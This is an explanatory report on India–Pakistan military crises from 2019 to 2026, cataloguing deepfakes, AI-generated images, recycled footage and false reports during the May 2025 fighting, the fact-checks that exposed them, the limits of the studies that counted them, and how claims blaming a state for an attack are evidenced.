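# Synthetic Media and Rapid Attribution Claims in India–Pakistan Military Crises

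## How India–Pakistan crises unfold and who speaks for each side

India and Pakistan are neighbouring nuclear powers that have fought four wars since independence in 1947. Three of those wars (1947–48, 1965 and 1999) were about Kashmir, a Himalayan region that both countries claim. The Line of Control, a ceasefire line they agreed in 1972, separates the parts of Kashmir that India and Pakistan govern, but it is not an agreed border. Armed groups have fought Indian rule in Kashmir since 1989. India accuses Pakistan of arming and directing them. Pakistan denies this, says it gives Kashmiris only political support, and accuses India of backing separatist fighters in the Pakistani province of Balochistan.

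False content has become a regular part of confrontations between India and Pakistan. Misinformation is false content of any kind. Disinformation is false content spread by someone who knows it is false, and that knowledge is often hard to prove. Some false content is synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video generated or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A deepfake is synthetic media in which a real, identifiable person appears to say or do something they did not. Much of the rest is recycled footage, which is genuine but comes from another place or time and is presented as current. Attribution is a public claim about which group or state carried out an attack.

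A crisis usually starts when militants attack Indian soldiers or civilians, most often in Kashmir. India blames a group based in Pakistan and accuses the Pakistani state of backing it. Pakistan denies involvement. India strikes across the Line of Control or beyond it, Pakistan strikes back, and outside governments, especially the United States, press both to stop. The pattern has exceptions. India did not strike after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. When Indian commandos crossed the Line of Control in 2016, eleven days after an attack at Uri killed 19 soldiers, Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so it had no need to retaliate.

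### Pulwama and Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber rammed a convoy of the Central Reserve Police Force (CRPF), an Indian paramilitary force, at Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir and killed 40 men. Jaish-e-Muhammad, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India called a Jaish camp near Balakot, well inside Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated with its own jets the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. It returned the pilot on 1 March, and the tension subsided.

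The two governments never agreed on what the bombs at Balakot had hit. India's foreign secretary spoke of "a very large number" of dead terrorists, and the president of the ruling party put the toll above 250, the Los Angeles Times reported that spring. Pakistan said there had been no casualties. The Indian air force gave no figures, and it did not admit until October that one of its own missiles had brought down an Indian helicopter on 27 February. Pakistan's military announced that it held two Indian pilots, then corrected the number to one.

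Indian television channels showed old footage of a Pakistani jet as if it had been filmed that day, and on 27 February Pakistani channels presented a 2016 picture of a crashed Indian jet as current. By then, the CRPF had assigned twelve soldiers to check posts about the Pulwama bombing, and they debunked about 20 stories in the days after the attack.

Experts told the Los Angeles Times that false stories had helped bring the two countries close to war. In the same article, Sadanand Dhume of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made nearly the opposite point. He said each side could declare victory and stop fighting because most citizens believed their own government's version of events. Both are opinions from the weeks after the crisis, given without evidence of what the leaders saw or believed.

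### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire, 22 April to 10 May 2025

*Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) is the fullest early reconstruction of the next crisis. The political scientist Christopher Clary published it eighteen days after the ceasefire and called it a rough draft.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. India pointed to Pakistan within a day, and Pakistan denied involvement. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the region's rivers, and on 24 April Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. By then, Clary writes, the debate was about the form and scale of India's response and no longer about whether India would respond.

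Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India launched Operation Sindoor, named after the red powder that married Hindu women wear. Indian forces hit nine sites, five in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. The strikes on Muridke and Bahawalpur reached deeper into Punjab than any Indian strike since 1971. India avoided military targets and described the strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Clary reads them more as a signal to Pakistan of what India intended than as an effort to destroy armed groups.

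India said its strikes had killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children. Clary doubts India's figure because Pakistan had ample warning and had worked to thin out the places India might hit. He does not confirm Pakistan's figure either, and thinks many of the civilians who died in the crisis were killed by shelling near the Line of Control, where more than 50 people died.

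Pakistan's air force fought back within hours and claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. The *Washington Post* found visual evidence of three crash sites in India and identified two of the wrecks as types that Pakistan does not fly. In the Stimson Center paper, Clary estimates that India lost up to four aircraft. India neither confirmed nor denied any loss until 31 May, when its chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, conceded that it had lost aircraft. He gave no number but rejected the figure of six. That August, the head of the Indian air force claimed that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft. Pakistan denied this.

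The evidence is least clear for the next two nights. India said that on the night of 7–8 May Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied this and any later attacks of this kind until the last night of the fighting. Videos, witness accounts and debris clearly show that Indian air defences were firing at something. Clary found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from those first mornings, but he accepts that the attacks took place. On the morning of 8 May India used drones to attack Pakistani air defence sites, including a radar at Lahore, and said it was responding in kind. Because Pakistan had denied attacking, its public could only see the Indian drones as new aggression, and its chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot".

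The fighting peaked on the night of 9–10 May. At about 1:45 am Pakistani time, the same spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in the Indian state of Punjab. No evidence for this has emerged. About 45 minutes later, India struck the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people there. It hit at least ten other sites that night, most of them air bases. Pakistan launched larger drones and Fatah missiles in an operation called Bunyan al-Marsous, a Quranic phrase for a solid wall. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the bases that India named. Pakistan claimed "major damages" at 15 Indian bases, but the images show almost no damage there. India admitted limited damage at four places. Clary concedes that small drone warheads may leave no damage visible to satellites, but Fatah missiles should have, so he thinks most or all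 of them missed or were intercepted.

The two armies agreed a ceasefire by telephone on the afternoon of 10 May. Donald Trump announced it first and credited American mediation. India said it had settled the matter directly with Pakistan, and denied agreeing to the talks at a neutral site that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had announced. Each side says the other asked for the truce. Chauhan, by then retired, was still saying in August 2026 that Pakistan had asked, in the Hindustan Times' *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting* (2026). Pakistan's military says it never did. Clary suggests that both sides may be partly sincere. Rubio was passing messages between them and may have presented the proposal to Pakistan as an Indian one, since India had been saying for days that it would stop if Pakistan did. Pakistan's repeated calls that morning do show that its army was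 keener to talk.

Fewer than 200 people seem to have died on the two sides combined. In *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026), Beenish Pervaiz, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, compares the crisis with the previous one. Pervaiz counts deep strikes across the international border, large-scale drone use and air combat beyond visual range as new, and the American role at the end as familiar.

### The nuclear background

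The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India's arsenal grew slightly in 2025 and that Pakistan is accumulating material for more weapons.

India and Pakistan differ more in nuclear posture than in arsenal size. Under its 2003 doctrine, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack, and threatens "massive" retaliation against a nuclear first strike. Pakistan, which has weaker conventional forces, refuses to make such a promise. It has never published a full doctrine, but its officials have said that losing a large part of its territory or armed forces could lead it to use nuclear weapons, and it has built short-range missiles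 to deter an Indian ground invasion. Its doctrine therefore depends on India's uncertainty about the threshold for nuclear use.

Overt nuclear signals were scarcer in May 2025 than in many earlier crises. The clearest came on the morning of 10 May, when Reuters reported at 7:30, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the arsenal. By 10:30 the defence minister had said that no meeting was scheduled. SIPRI considers it likely that some of the bases India struck have nuclear-related roles. Rumours that India had also hit a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills were based on misleading videos and false reports of a radiation leak, and the Indian air force denied the strike. Clary judges that India stayed well short of the nuclear threshold, but he finds too little evidence to say whether Pakistan's commanders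 saw it that way.

### Official voices, television and X

The Indian government speaks through its ministries. During the fighting, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, the top civil servant at the Ministry of External Affairs, briefed the press daily alongside two military officers, and the Press Information Bureau published the statements. The bureau also runs PIB Fact Check, a unit that has rebutted claims about the government since 2019 and did so on X throughout the crisis. The unit is not neutral, because it is a government office and its remit does not include correcting ministers.

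In a crisis, Pakistan speaks mainly through Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the media office of its armed forces. The head of ISPR, a serving general (Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry in 2025), gives the most important press conferences. Civilian ministers also speak, and their statements don't always match ISPR's. On 8 May 2025, the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that the two countries' national security advisers were in contact. On 9 May, ISPR said that there had been no direct talks.

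Clary found that Pakistan's government made many claims it could not support and that India's was more restrained. That is a fair account of their claims, but a government can also mislead by keeping quiet, and India stayed silent about its lost aircraft for more than three weeks. Journalists close to the Indian government supplied some of the details that officials withheld, but their accounts sometimes conflicted. Some said that India's Russian-made S-400 air defence system hardly took part, while others said that it fired more than ten times.

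Television was a more prominent source than any ministry. In April India's information ministry had told channels not to broadcast live coverage of military movements. On the night of 8 May, several still reported, falsely, that Indian forces had attacked Karachi and that Islamabad had fallen. Pakistani media more often erred by repeating the military's claims. *The Express Tribune*, an English-language daily, ran ISPR's story of the six stray missiles under the headline "India goes ballistic, hits own people".

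Pakistan also restored access to X on 7 May 2025, within hours of the first Indian strikes. The government had blocked the platform in February 2024, days after a disputed general election, and later cited national security. During the block, officials kept posting there while ordinary users needed a virtual private network. The government may have wanted its citizens to join the online argument with India, though the timing is the main evidence for that.

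### Since the ceasefire

The truce has held, with breaches. In the first major one, in July 2026, Indian troops fought for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control against what Indian sources called infiltrators, according to Anastasia Kunitsyna (2026) of the Russian state outlet Vesti, relaying the Indian channel NDTV. Neither government has softened its position. Northlines' *Pakistan threatens India of war at whims over Indus Waters Treaty tensions* (2026) reported that in June Pakistan's defence minister said his country could resort to force if it saw a threat to its water. In July his Indian counterpart ruled out talks on anything except Pakistani-administered Kashmir, according to Kashmir Reader's *Kargil Vijay Diwas* (2026). On 11 November gunmen wounded three CRPF men at a checkpoint in Kulgam district. Hindustan Times' *3 CRPF men injured as terrorists open fire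 at checkpost* (2026) reported that it was the third militant attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in five months. Within three days the security forces had questioned more than 500 people, and investigators suspected a local man and two Pakistanis from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, according to Outlook India's *Kulgam CRPF Attack* (2026).

A larger attack followed in early December, and this time Pakistan accused India. Militants raided the camp of the Reko Diq copper and gold mine in Balochistan and killed eight hostages, including an Australian and two South Africans, according to the Associated Press' *Pakistan accuses Indian spy agency of orchestrating deadly mine attack* (2026). The Balochistan Liberation Front, a separatist group, claimed the raid. Pakistan's interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, said on 6 December that India's foreign intelligence agency, RAW, had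 helped to plan it. India rejected the charge the same day as one of Pakistan's "poorly orchestrated gimmicks", according to IANS's *India rejects Pakistan's 'baseless allegations' on Balochistan attack* (2026). The death toll was still unsettled that day, when Zaigham Naqvi's *RAW directly involved in planning Reko Diq attack, says Naqvi* (2026), in *The Express Tribune*, reported four dead hostages, half the number that the Pakistani government had announced the day before.

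## What kinds of fakes circulated and how common each was

False content about the fighting of May 2025 came in six main kinds: deepfakes, wholly generated images and videos, video game footage, recycled footage, forged documents and plain false reports. Only the first two require AI. The kinds often appeared together, because when a rumour started as one sentence on X, people soon posted pictures that seemed to prove it.

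### Six kinds of fake

Recycled footage takes the least effort because the uploader only has to write a new caption. Indian news outlets including Aaj Tak and ABP News presented October 2023 footage of Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan. India's ruling party, the BJP, did the same with a montage of Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli air base. Both examples come from *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025), a review by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM of its own work from May 2025.

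Pakistani accounts passed off an Indian MiG-21 that crashed in Punjab in 2021 and a MiG-29 that crashed in Rajasthan in 2024 as Rafale fighters that Pakistan had just shot down. One post of the MiG-29 drew 611,300 views, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank. When critics objected that the picture was unrelated, the account's owner, a self-described independent journalist, called it "illustrative".

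Recycled footage is usually easy to expose, because the original still exists. BOOM's fact-checkers traced a video of supposed damage at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base to the airport in Khartoum, and one of the aircraft in it had "Sudan" written on its tail.

Some fakes were footage from military simulation games such as Arma 3, War Thunder and Digital Combat Simulator, which uploaders captioned, set to patriotic music and presented as real combat. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a Washington think tank, recorded 2.2 million views for one clip that supposedly showed Pakistani jets going down over Bhuj in western India. Pakistani users posted simulated footage of JF-17 jets striking deep inside India. On 8 May an official Pakistani government account also used game footage, posting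 a montage that promised a "befitting reply" to India and included a clip from Arma 3. ISD counted 2.4 million views.

Wholly generated images and videos have no original for a fact-checker to find. NewsMeter searched without success for the source of a video of burning aircraft, which Pakistani users shared as proof that the Indian air base at Udhampur had been destroyed. Its fact-check, *Udhampur airbase destroyed by Pakistani JF-17 fighter jets*, had to rely on signs of AI generation in the video itself. The Quint, an Indian news site, noticed that a picture of a crashed Rafale still carried the logo of Meta AI, the image generator that produced it.

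The generated image with the largest recorded audience appeared on X on 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. It showed a stadium in ruins, with the caption "Rawalpindi stadium" and the hashtag of the Indian operation. It had 9.6 million views, 129,000 likes and 12,700 reposts when CSOH recorded it. Geo News' *Claims that Rawalpindi cricket stadium was destroyed in Indian attack are false* later put the views at 11.4 million.

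The AI-generated picture of a destroyed Rawalpindi Cricket Stadium followed a real event, in which a drone came down at or near the stadium on 8 May, hours before a match. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found a report that part of the stadium was damaged, while Geo, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that the damage was nearby. Geo's reporter photographed the stadium intact on 15 May. The fake showed three tiers of stands, where the real stadium has two, and green trees beside the wreckage. BOOM published its correction, *Viral Image Showing The Destruction Of Rawalpindi Cricket Stadium Is AI Generated* (Trisha, 2025), three days after the post.

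Some fakes were forged documents that relied on the authority of an institution. One false circular claimed that all university exams in India were cancelled because of the fighting. Another document announced that Imran Khan, the former Pakistani prime minister, had died in jail. Khan's party confirmed that the announcement was fake, but its spelling errors and missing signature should have raised doubts earlier.

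Plain false reports contain no fabricated evidence. Zee News, ABP News and other Indian channels reported that a Pakistani "terrorist" named Qari Mohammad Iqbal had died in Poonch, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Cross-border shelling had killed Iqbal, a 46-year-old local seminary teacher, and the Poonch police called the reports baseless. Pakistan's state news agency reported that JF-17 jets had destroyed one of India's S-400 air defence systems. *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), by the Indian media watchdog Newslaundry, describes that story as entirely fictitious.

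False reports of an attack on Karachi port combined several kinds of fakes. At about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X announced that the whole port was "in ashes". The post drew 2 million views over the next four days. To illustrate the claim, another account posted video of a January 2025 plane crash in Philadelphia, which drew 2.9 million views, and a third posted a stock photograph of the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant firing a missile. ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack based on such claims. Several outlets ran the story with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill, and an Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared it.

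On 9 May the Karachi port's X account announced "heavy damage" from an Indian strike. The port authorities said hackers had taken over the account. In *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Hogan (2025) writes that people in Karachi at first feared an imminent attack. Some then filmed themselves drinking tea outdoors and set the videos beside the Indian headlines.

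### How voice cloning and lip-syncing work

The deepfakes of May 2025 mostly showed leaders saying things they had never said. One showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat. Others showed India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and two of his senior ministers apologising to Pakistan.

A voice-cloning tool is a speech generator trained on recordings of many people, so it can separate the words in a recording from the qualities that distinguish one speaker from another, such as pitch, timbre and accent. The user supplies a sample of the target's voice, which is easy to find for anyone who speaks on television, and types a script. The tool then generates speech from the script in that voice. A lip-syncing tool takes an existing video and the new soundtrack, and redraws only the mouth and lower face in each frame to match the sounds.

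*Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers a clip in which Trump appears to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire. Its maker started with footage of a White House news conference from September 2020. Dominic Lees of the University of Reading, who examined the clip, pointed to the unnatural rhythm of the speech, the blurred lips and the lack of detail inside the mouth. He said almost every deepfake of this sort also has background music to hide the poor quality of the cloned voice. In an earlier fake, which circulated from 1 May, Trump appears to threaten to "erase Pakistan" if it attacks India.

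The method leaves most of the picture unchanged, so a reverse image search can lead to the original video, but a detector that examines only the images may classify the clip as genuine.

### The Chaudhry deepfake, 8–9 May 2025

The deepfake that got furthest into the news shows Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the head of ISPR, at a press briefing. Speaking a mixture of English and Urdu, he appears to "regret to confirm" the loss of two JF-17s, the fighter that Pakistan developed with China. He then appears to call the loss an emotional blow, pray for the families of the dead and urge India to choose dialogue. The video lasts 1 minute 37 seconds and ends mid-sentence.

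The pictures come from a real press conference that Chaudhry gave on 27 December 2024. Alt News found the recording on ISPR's YouTube channel and matched a shot of the audience, in which the same journalists sit in the same order in the same clothes. Two other Indian fact-checks, BOOM's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee) and NewsMeter's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets* (Alam, 2025), independently reached the same date. But The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* matched the clip to Chaudhry's briefing of 8 May 2025, and The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* also took it for an edit of that day's briefing. The December date is very probably right, because the match with the seated journalists is more specific evidence.

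The clip surfaced on 8 May, the second day of the fighting. None of the fact-checks identifies the first uploader. Accounts that spread it on X included those of the Indian journalist Harsh Vardhan Tripathi, the channel Sudarshan News and several Hindu nationalist influencers. It also circulated on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and readers sent it to BOOM's tip line to ask whether it was real.

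Established news organisations ran it the same day. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip. *The Times of India* published a story headlined "Pakistan admits India shot down 2 of its JK-17 jets", misnaming the aircraft, and *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* published similar stories. Alt News found that News18 Bangla, *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* later took their items down. *The Times of India* rewrote its headline and text, but the story's web address still contained the old headline.

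The evidence that the clip was fake came mostly from its audio. Chaudhry speaks only Urdu in the December recording, while the fake speech is largely in English. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told BOOM that models trained to separate natural from generated speech "convincingly flag the voice as AI-generated", and that the mouth movements did not match the audio. Alt News ran the clip through the detector Hive, which rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and the visuals only 3%. Pakistan's Soch Fact Check noticed that the voice did not sound like Chaudhry's and that no Pakistani channel had broadcast such a briefing.

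The flaws were less obvious to Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a Pakistani NGO, who told ABC that the lip-sync was "nearly perfect". She said only the Urdu dialect and some words that Indians typically mispronounce gave the fake away. Oddly, the script also had a Pakistani general call the fighting Operation Sindoor, which is India's name for it.

The first public correction came on 8 May, hours after the video appeared, when an open-source analysis account on X called it AI-altered. BOOM published Farid's expert confirmation about a day later, at 1:15 pm Indian time on 9 May, and NewsMeter followed at 5 pm. The two most viewed copies that ISD found on X had 824,800 and 365,000 views by 14 May, but neither received a Community Note, a correction that users can attach to a post.

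Alam found no statement from the Indian government or army claiming that India had shot down two JF-17s. Viewers who trusted the clip therefore believed Pakistan had admitted losing jets that India had not officially claimed to have shot down. Exposing the fake did not settle whether Pakistan had lost any jets, which the two governments still dispute.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The Chaudhry clip is a real video with a false soundtrack, so whether it counts as "mostly fake" depends on what a checker measures. It is plainly a deepfake if the test is whether a real person appears to say something they did not say, and that test also works when only a small part is false. A later clip used a genuine speech by India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, but altered one section to make him seem to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers to Pakistan. Soch Fact Check ran the clip through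 a voice detector in sections. The altered section scored 1 out of 100 for authenticity and the rest scored 98, a difference that a single score for the whole video would have hidden. The Pakistani daily Dawn compared the clip with the full speech, in which Dwivedi really had said that the next war "may happen soon".

A fake can also stay close to something the person really said. After General Chauhan admitted that India had lost aircraft, a deepfake showed him making a false admission about jet losses. Viewers who remembered the real admission had less reason to doubt the false one. BOOM identified the deepfake partly from a microphone floating in mid-air and a distorted badge on his uniform.

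AI can alter a picture of a real event. In May 2025 an image of a wrecked hangar at Pakistan's Bholari air base circulated widely. A satellite photograph taken on 11 May shows damage to the hangar's roof, but someone had used AI to "enhance" the circulated image, which changed what it showed. The practice has spread since. Al-Monitor (2026) carried an AFP report on a picture of an American pilot meeting a Kuwaiti after parachuting from a jet during the war in the Middle East. Although the meeting appears to be genuine, the pilot has four fingers on each hand and the file contains an invisible watermark from Google's AI. Such images are synthetic media to the extent that the added detail is false, but calling them simply fakes would suggest that the events never happened.

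Some fakes could also be counted as either forged documents or AI-generated images. One was an image of the front page of London's *Daily Telegraph*, dated 10 May 2025, that called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* reports that, according to the newspaper, no such headline exists in its archives. Full Fact thought the page might be AI-generated, while *Viral 'Daily Telegraph' Clipping Praising Pakistan Air Force is AI-Generated*, by the Indian fact-checking group DFRAC, states that it is. The image had been online since at least 11 May, and on 15 May Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, cited the supposed praise in the Senate.

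Satire is harder to classify. One AI image that circulated on X shows Modi directing Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, to sign the ceasefire agreement. CSOH lists it with the fabrications, but its maker may have meant it as a gloating cartoon. By the definition used for Chaudhry, it is a deepfake either way, because it shows two real people doing something they did not do. It becomes misinformation when someone presents it as a real photograph.

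*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes obvious uses of AI from hidden ones, based on interviews with 72 fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants in India and Taiwan around the 2024 elections. Indian creators often made the AI obvious on purpose, to persuade people without the legal and reputational risks of deceiving them. A screenshot can still mislead people, because it may leave out a label or joke in the original caption.

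Daepp and colleagues found that the word "deepfake" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it for any content made by generative AI, while others use it only for certain images of people. In its review of May 2025, BOOM counted 13 fact-checks involving AI: seven videos, three AI images and three deepfakes. Under a broader definition, some of those seven videos would also be deepfakes.

### What the counts measure

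CSOH's researchers describe recycled footage as the dominant technique on both sides but give no count for each kind of fake. They took hashtags and keywords from reports by fact-checkers, including Alt News, BOOM, AFP and BBC Verify. They then added Hindi and Urdu versions and collected 1,200 posts from several platforms. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts, whose blue ticks X sells by subscription, and 73 carried Community Notes.

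ISD analysts identified false claims from media reports, official statements and Community Notes, then used the monitoring tool Brandwatch to find the posts on X from 6 to 11 May that had spread them furthest. ISD documented these cases well and gave view counts, but did not estimate how many false posts there were.

In *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, which the DRF published in August 2026, Khan, Khan and colleagues covered more platforms and a longer period. They collected posts from X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky between May and December 2025 and sorted them by hand. They classed about 1,100 as disinformation, hate speech, gendered disinformation, AI-generated content or malinformation, which usually means true information used to cause harm, so the total is not a count of fakes. They also described material that the other studies mostly passed over. Pakistani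 accounts on TikTok and elsewhere shared AI-generated videos that sexualised Indian women, often Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh, an air force pilot who was falsely rumoured to be in Pakistani captivity.

Most of the posts in the DRF study came from Indian accounts, but this does not show that Indians were more inclined than Pakistanis to post falsehoods. India has about six times Pakistan's population, and Pakistan had blocked X for more than a year before 7 May. The study concentrated on English and Urdu, so it probably missed much of what circulated in Hindi. Its data on Indian posts came from CSOH, so the DRF and CSOH studies are not fully independent.

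These three studies used purposive samples, meaning the researchers chose posts for their relevance to the question instead of drawing them at random from everything on a platform. Such samples can show that a kind of fake existed, what it looked like and how many views a given copy had, but not what share of all posts about the conflict were false, because nobody counted the true ones. The 41% figure for verified accounts has the same limit. Its meaning depends on whether those accounts wrote, for example, 10% or 60% of all posts about the fighting.

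BOOM published the most precise figure for recycled material, reporting that 64.4% of its fact-checks contained "old and unrelated claims". That percentage covers all 101 fact-checks it published in May 2025, in English, Hindi and Bangla, but only 69 of them concerned the conflict. The other 32 dealt with matters such as state elections and Covid-19. At least 33 of the 69 conflict fact-checks, or almost half, must have involved old or unrelated material, because 65 of the 101 did and at most 32 of those were about other subjects. AI was involved in 13 of the 101 fact-checks (13%), and in at most 19% of those about the conflict.

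Recycled material clearly outnumbered AI material among the claims BOOM checked, and CSOH's researchers had a similar impression. But BOOM's tally covers only the claims its staff chose to check. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are spreading fast and that they can prove false, so they are more likely to check an old video with a findable original than an unsourced rumour. They were also overwhelmed. In Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, the fact-checker Uzair Rizvi recalled that "a month's worth of misinformation bombarded social media within a few hours".

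None of these figures include private messages. The Chaudhry clip spread on WhatsApp, where neither researchers nor the company can read forwarded messages, and nobody knows how many people saw it there. The DRF researchers acknowledge that some narratives may have circulated more widely than their data suggest.

None of the counts measures belief either. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and the viewer may have laughed at it or reposted it to mock it. The CSOH researchers nevertheless conclude that false content shaped public perception and pushed decision-makers into more rigid positions, and Dad told ABC that the Chaudhry deepfake had succeeded in damaging Pakistani morale. They may be right, but they offer no surveys or experiments as evidence. The DRF study explicitly does not claim to measure the effect on public opinion. The best evidence that people believed some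 of the fakes is indirect: editors ran them, a foreign minister repeated one in parliament, and some residents of Karachi were afraid.

### Whether AI's share has grown

BOOM published 97 fact-checks involving AI in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026). Their share of all its fact-checks rose from 8.35% in 2024 to 20.5% in 2025. The rise was not mainly about Pakistan. Chowdhury classes 78 of the 219 as "AI slop", synthetic filler that people post to attract clicks, such as fakes of celebrities at a Hindu festival they never attended.

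AI cases made up 13% of fact-checks in May 2025, the month of the fighting (13 of 101), and 21% in the rest of the year (206 of 966, after subtracting May from the annual totals). A likely reason is that in the first hours of a crisis, putting a false caption on an old video is the quickest way to make a fake, and there is plenty of real war footage to use. Deepfakes of officials work better later, when there are interviews and speeches to clone and alter.

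By December 2025, BOOM had published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media connected with the rivalry, according to its article *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*. Many of the fakes came from accounts that BOOM traced to Pakistan, and they regularly targeted India's military commanders. Hours after an Indian pilot died in the crash of a Tejas fighter at the Dubai Air Show that November, a deepfake showed the head of India's air force scolding the government for buying Indian-made jets. Pamposh Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that tests suspect media for fact-checkers, told BOOM that the commanders had become more visible since the fighting, which made them easier to fake. BOOM mainly checks what reaches Indian audiences, so its figures are much less informative about deepfakes of Pakistani leaders that circulate in Pakistan.

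Tallies from outside the region also rose in 2026. Agência Brasil (2026), the Brazilian state news agency, reported on an international study that counted fact-checks identifying AI-made falsehoods. There were 160 in 2023, 578 in 2025, and 205 in 2026 by March. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 32% of the 3,876 fact-checked claims it gathered worldwide in the first five months of 2026. These two collections and BOOM's used different methods, so their figures don't form a single trend. Some of the increase may also reflect better detectors and more interest among fact-checkers.

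Doctored satellite images appeared during the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025, but experts told the German broadcaster DW that they had become far more widespread in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. AI tools now let anyone add destruction to a real satellite picture from Google Earth. Such fakes matter for South Asia because commercial satellite images were the main independent evidence of what the strikes of 10 May 2025 hit.

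The fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan is the nearest regional comparison, but the evidence is thin. The DRF researchers write that misleading claims, recycled videos and fabricated footage of attacks by both sides flooded social media during the 2025 border clashes, and that the same tactics continued into 2026. They give no numbers and do not separate AI-made footage from other fabrications. Their account suggests that recycled videos remained common in the region after May 2025, but it does not show whether AI's share of the fakes grew from one conflict to the next.

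## Blaming a state for an attack

The fighting of May 2025 grew out of a dispute over who was responsible for the killings at Pahalgam two weeks earlier. Attribution usually comes as a single accusation, such as "Pakistan did this", which can contain four claims: that certain people fired the guns, that a certain group organised them, that a state supports the group, and that the state ordered the attack. A government can be right about some of these claims and wrong about others.

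### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Police identify the gunmen from witnesses, cartridge cases, phone records and, if they catch or kill the attackers, items found on them. Linking the gunmen to a group takes evidence of membership, money or instructions. A claim of responsibility helps, but militant groups sometimes falsely claim or deny attacks, so investigators look for details in the claim that only the organisers could have known.

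Evidence of state support builds up over years. Training camps, funding, and leaders who live openly and never stand trial can show that a state supports a group, even if nothing connects the state to a particular attack. The claim that the state ordered the attack requires that connection, for example an intercepted instruction or testimony from a handler working for the state. Such evidence rarely becomes public, so this claim is the hardest of the four to prove or disprove.

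International law distinguishes between supporting an armed group and controlling it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels in Nicaragua. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' crimes, because the evidence did not show that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. By that test, proof that Pakistan had sheltered a militant group for decades would not by itself be enough to attribute the group's latest attack to Pakistan.

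### Pahalgam, 22 April to 8 May 2025

The Resistance Front (TRF) appeared in Kashmir in 2019, after India revoked the special constitutional status of the part it governs. India says the group is a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. On 22 April 2025, a message in TRF's name claimed responsibility for the Pahalgam attack on Telegram, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. Indian investigators later said the message appeared about two and a half hours after the shooting. Global Voices' *Pahalgam attack raises tensions between India and Pakistan amid disinformation surge* (2025) reports that the message gave the demographic changes that followed the 2019 decision as the motive. UN experts who monitor sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State reported to the UN Security Council (2025) that TRF published a photograph of the site the same day and repeated its claim the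 next.

Pakistan's first official reaction, on 23 April, was mild. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Spokesperson Regarding Attack in Anantnag District* (2025) expressed concern at the loss of tourists' lives and offered condolences. It did not blame anyone or deny anything, since India had not yet officially accused Pakistan.

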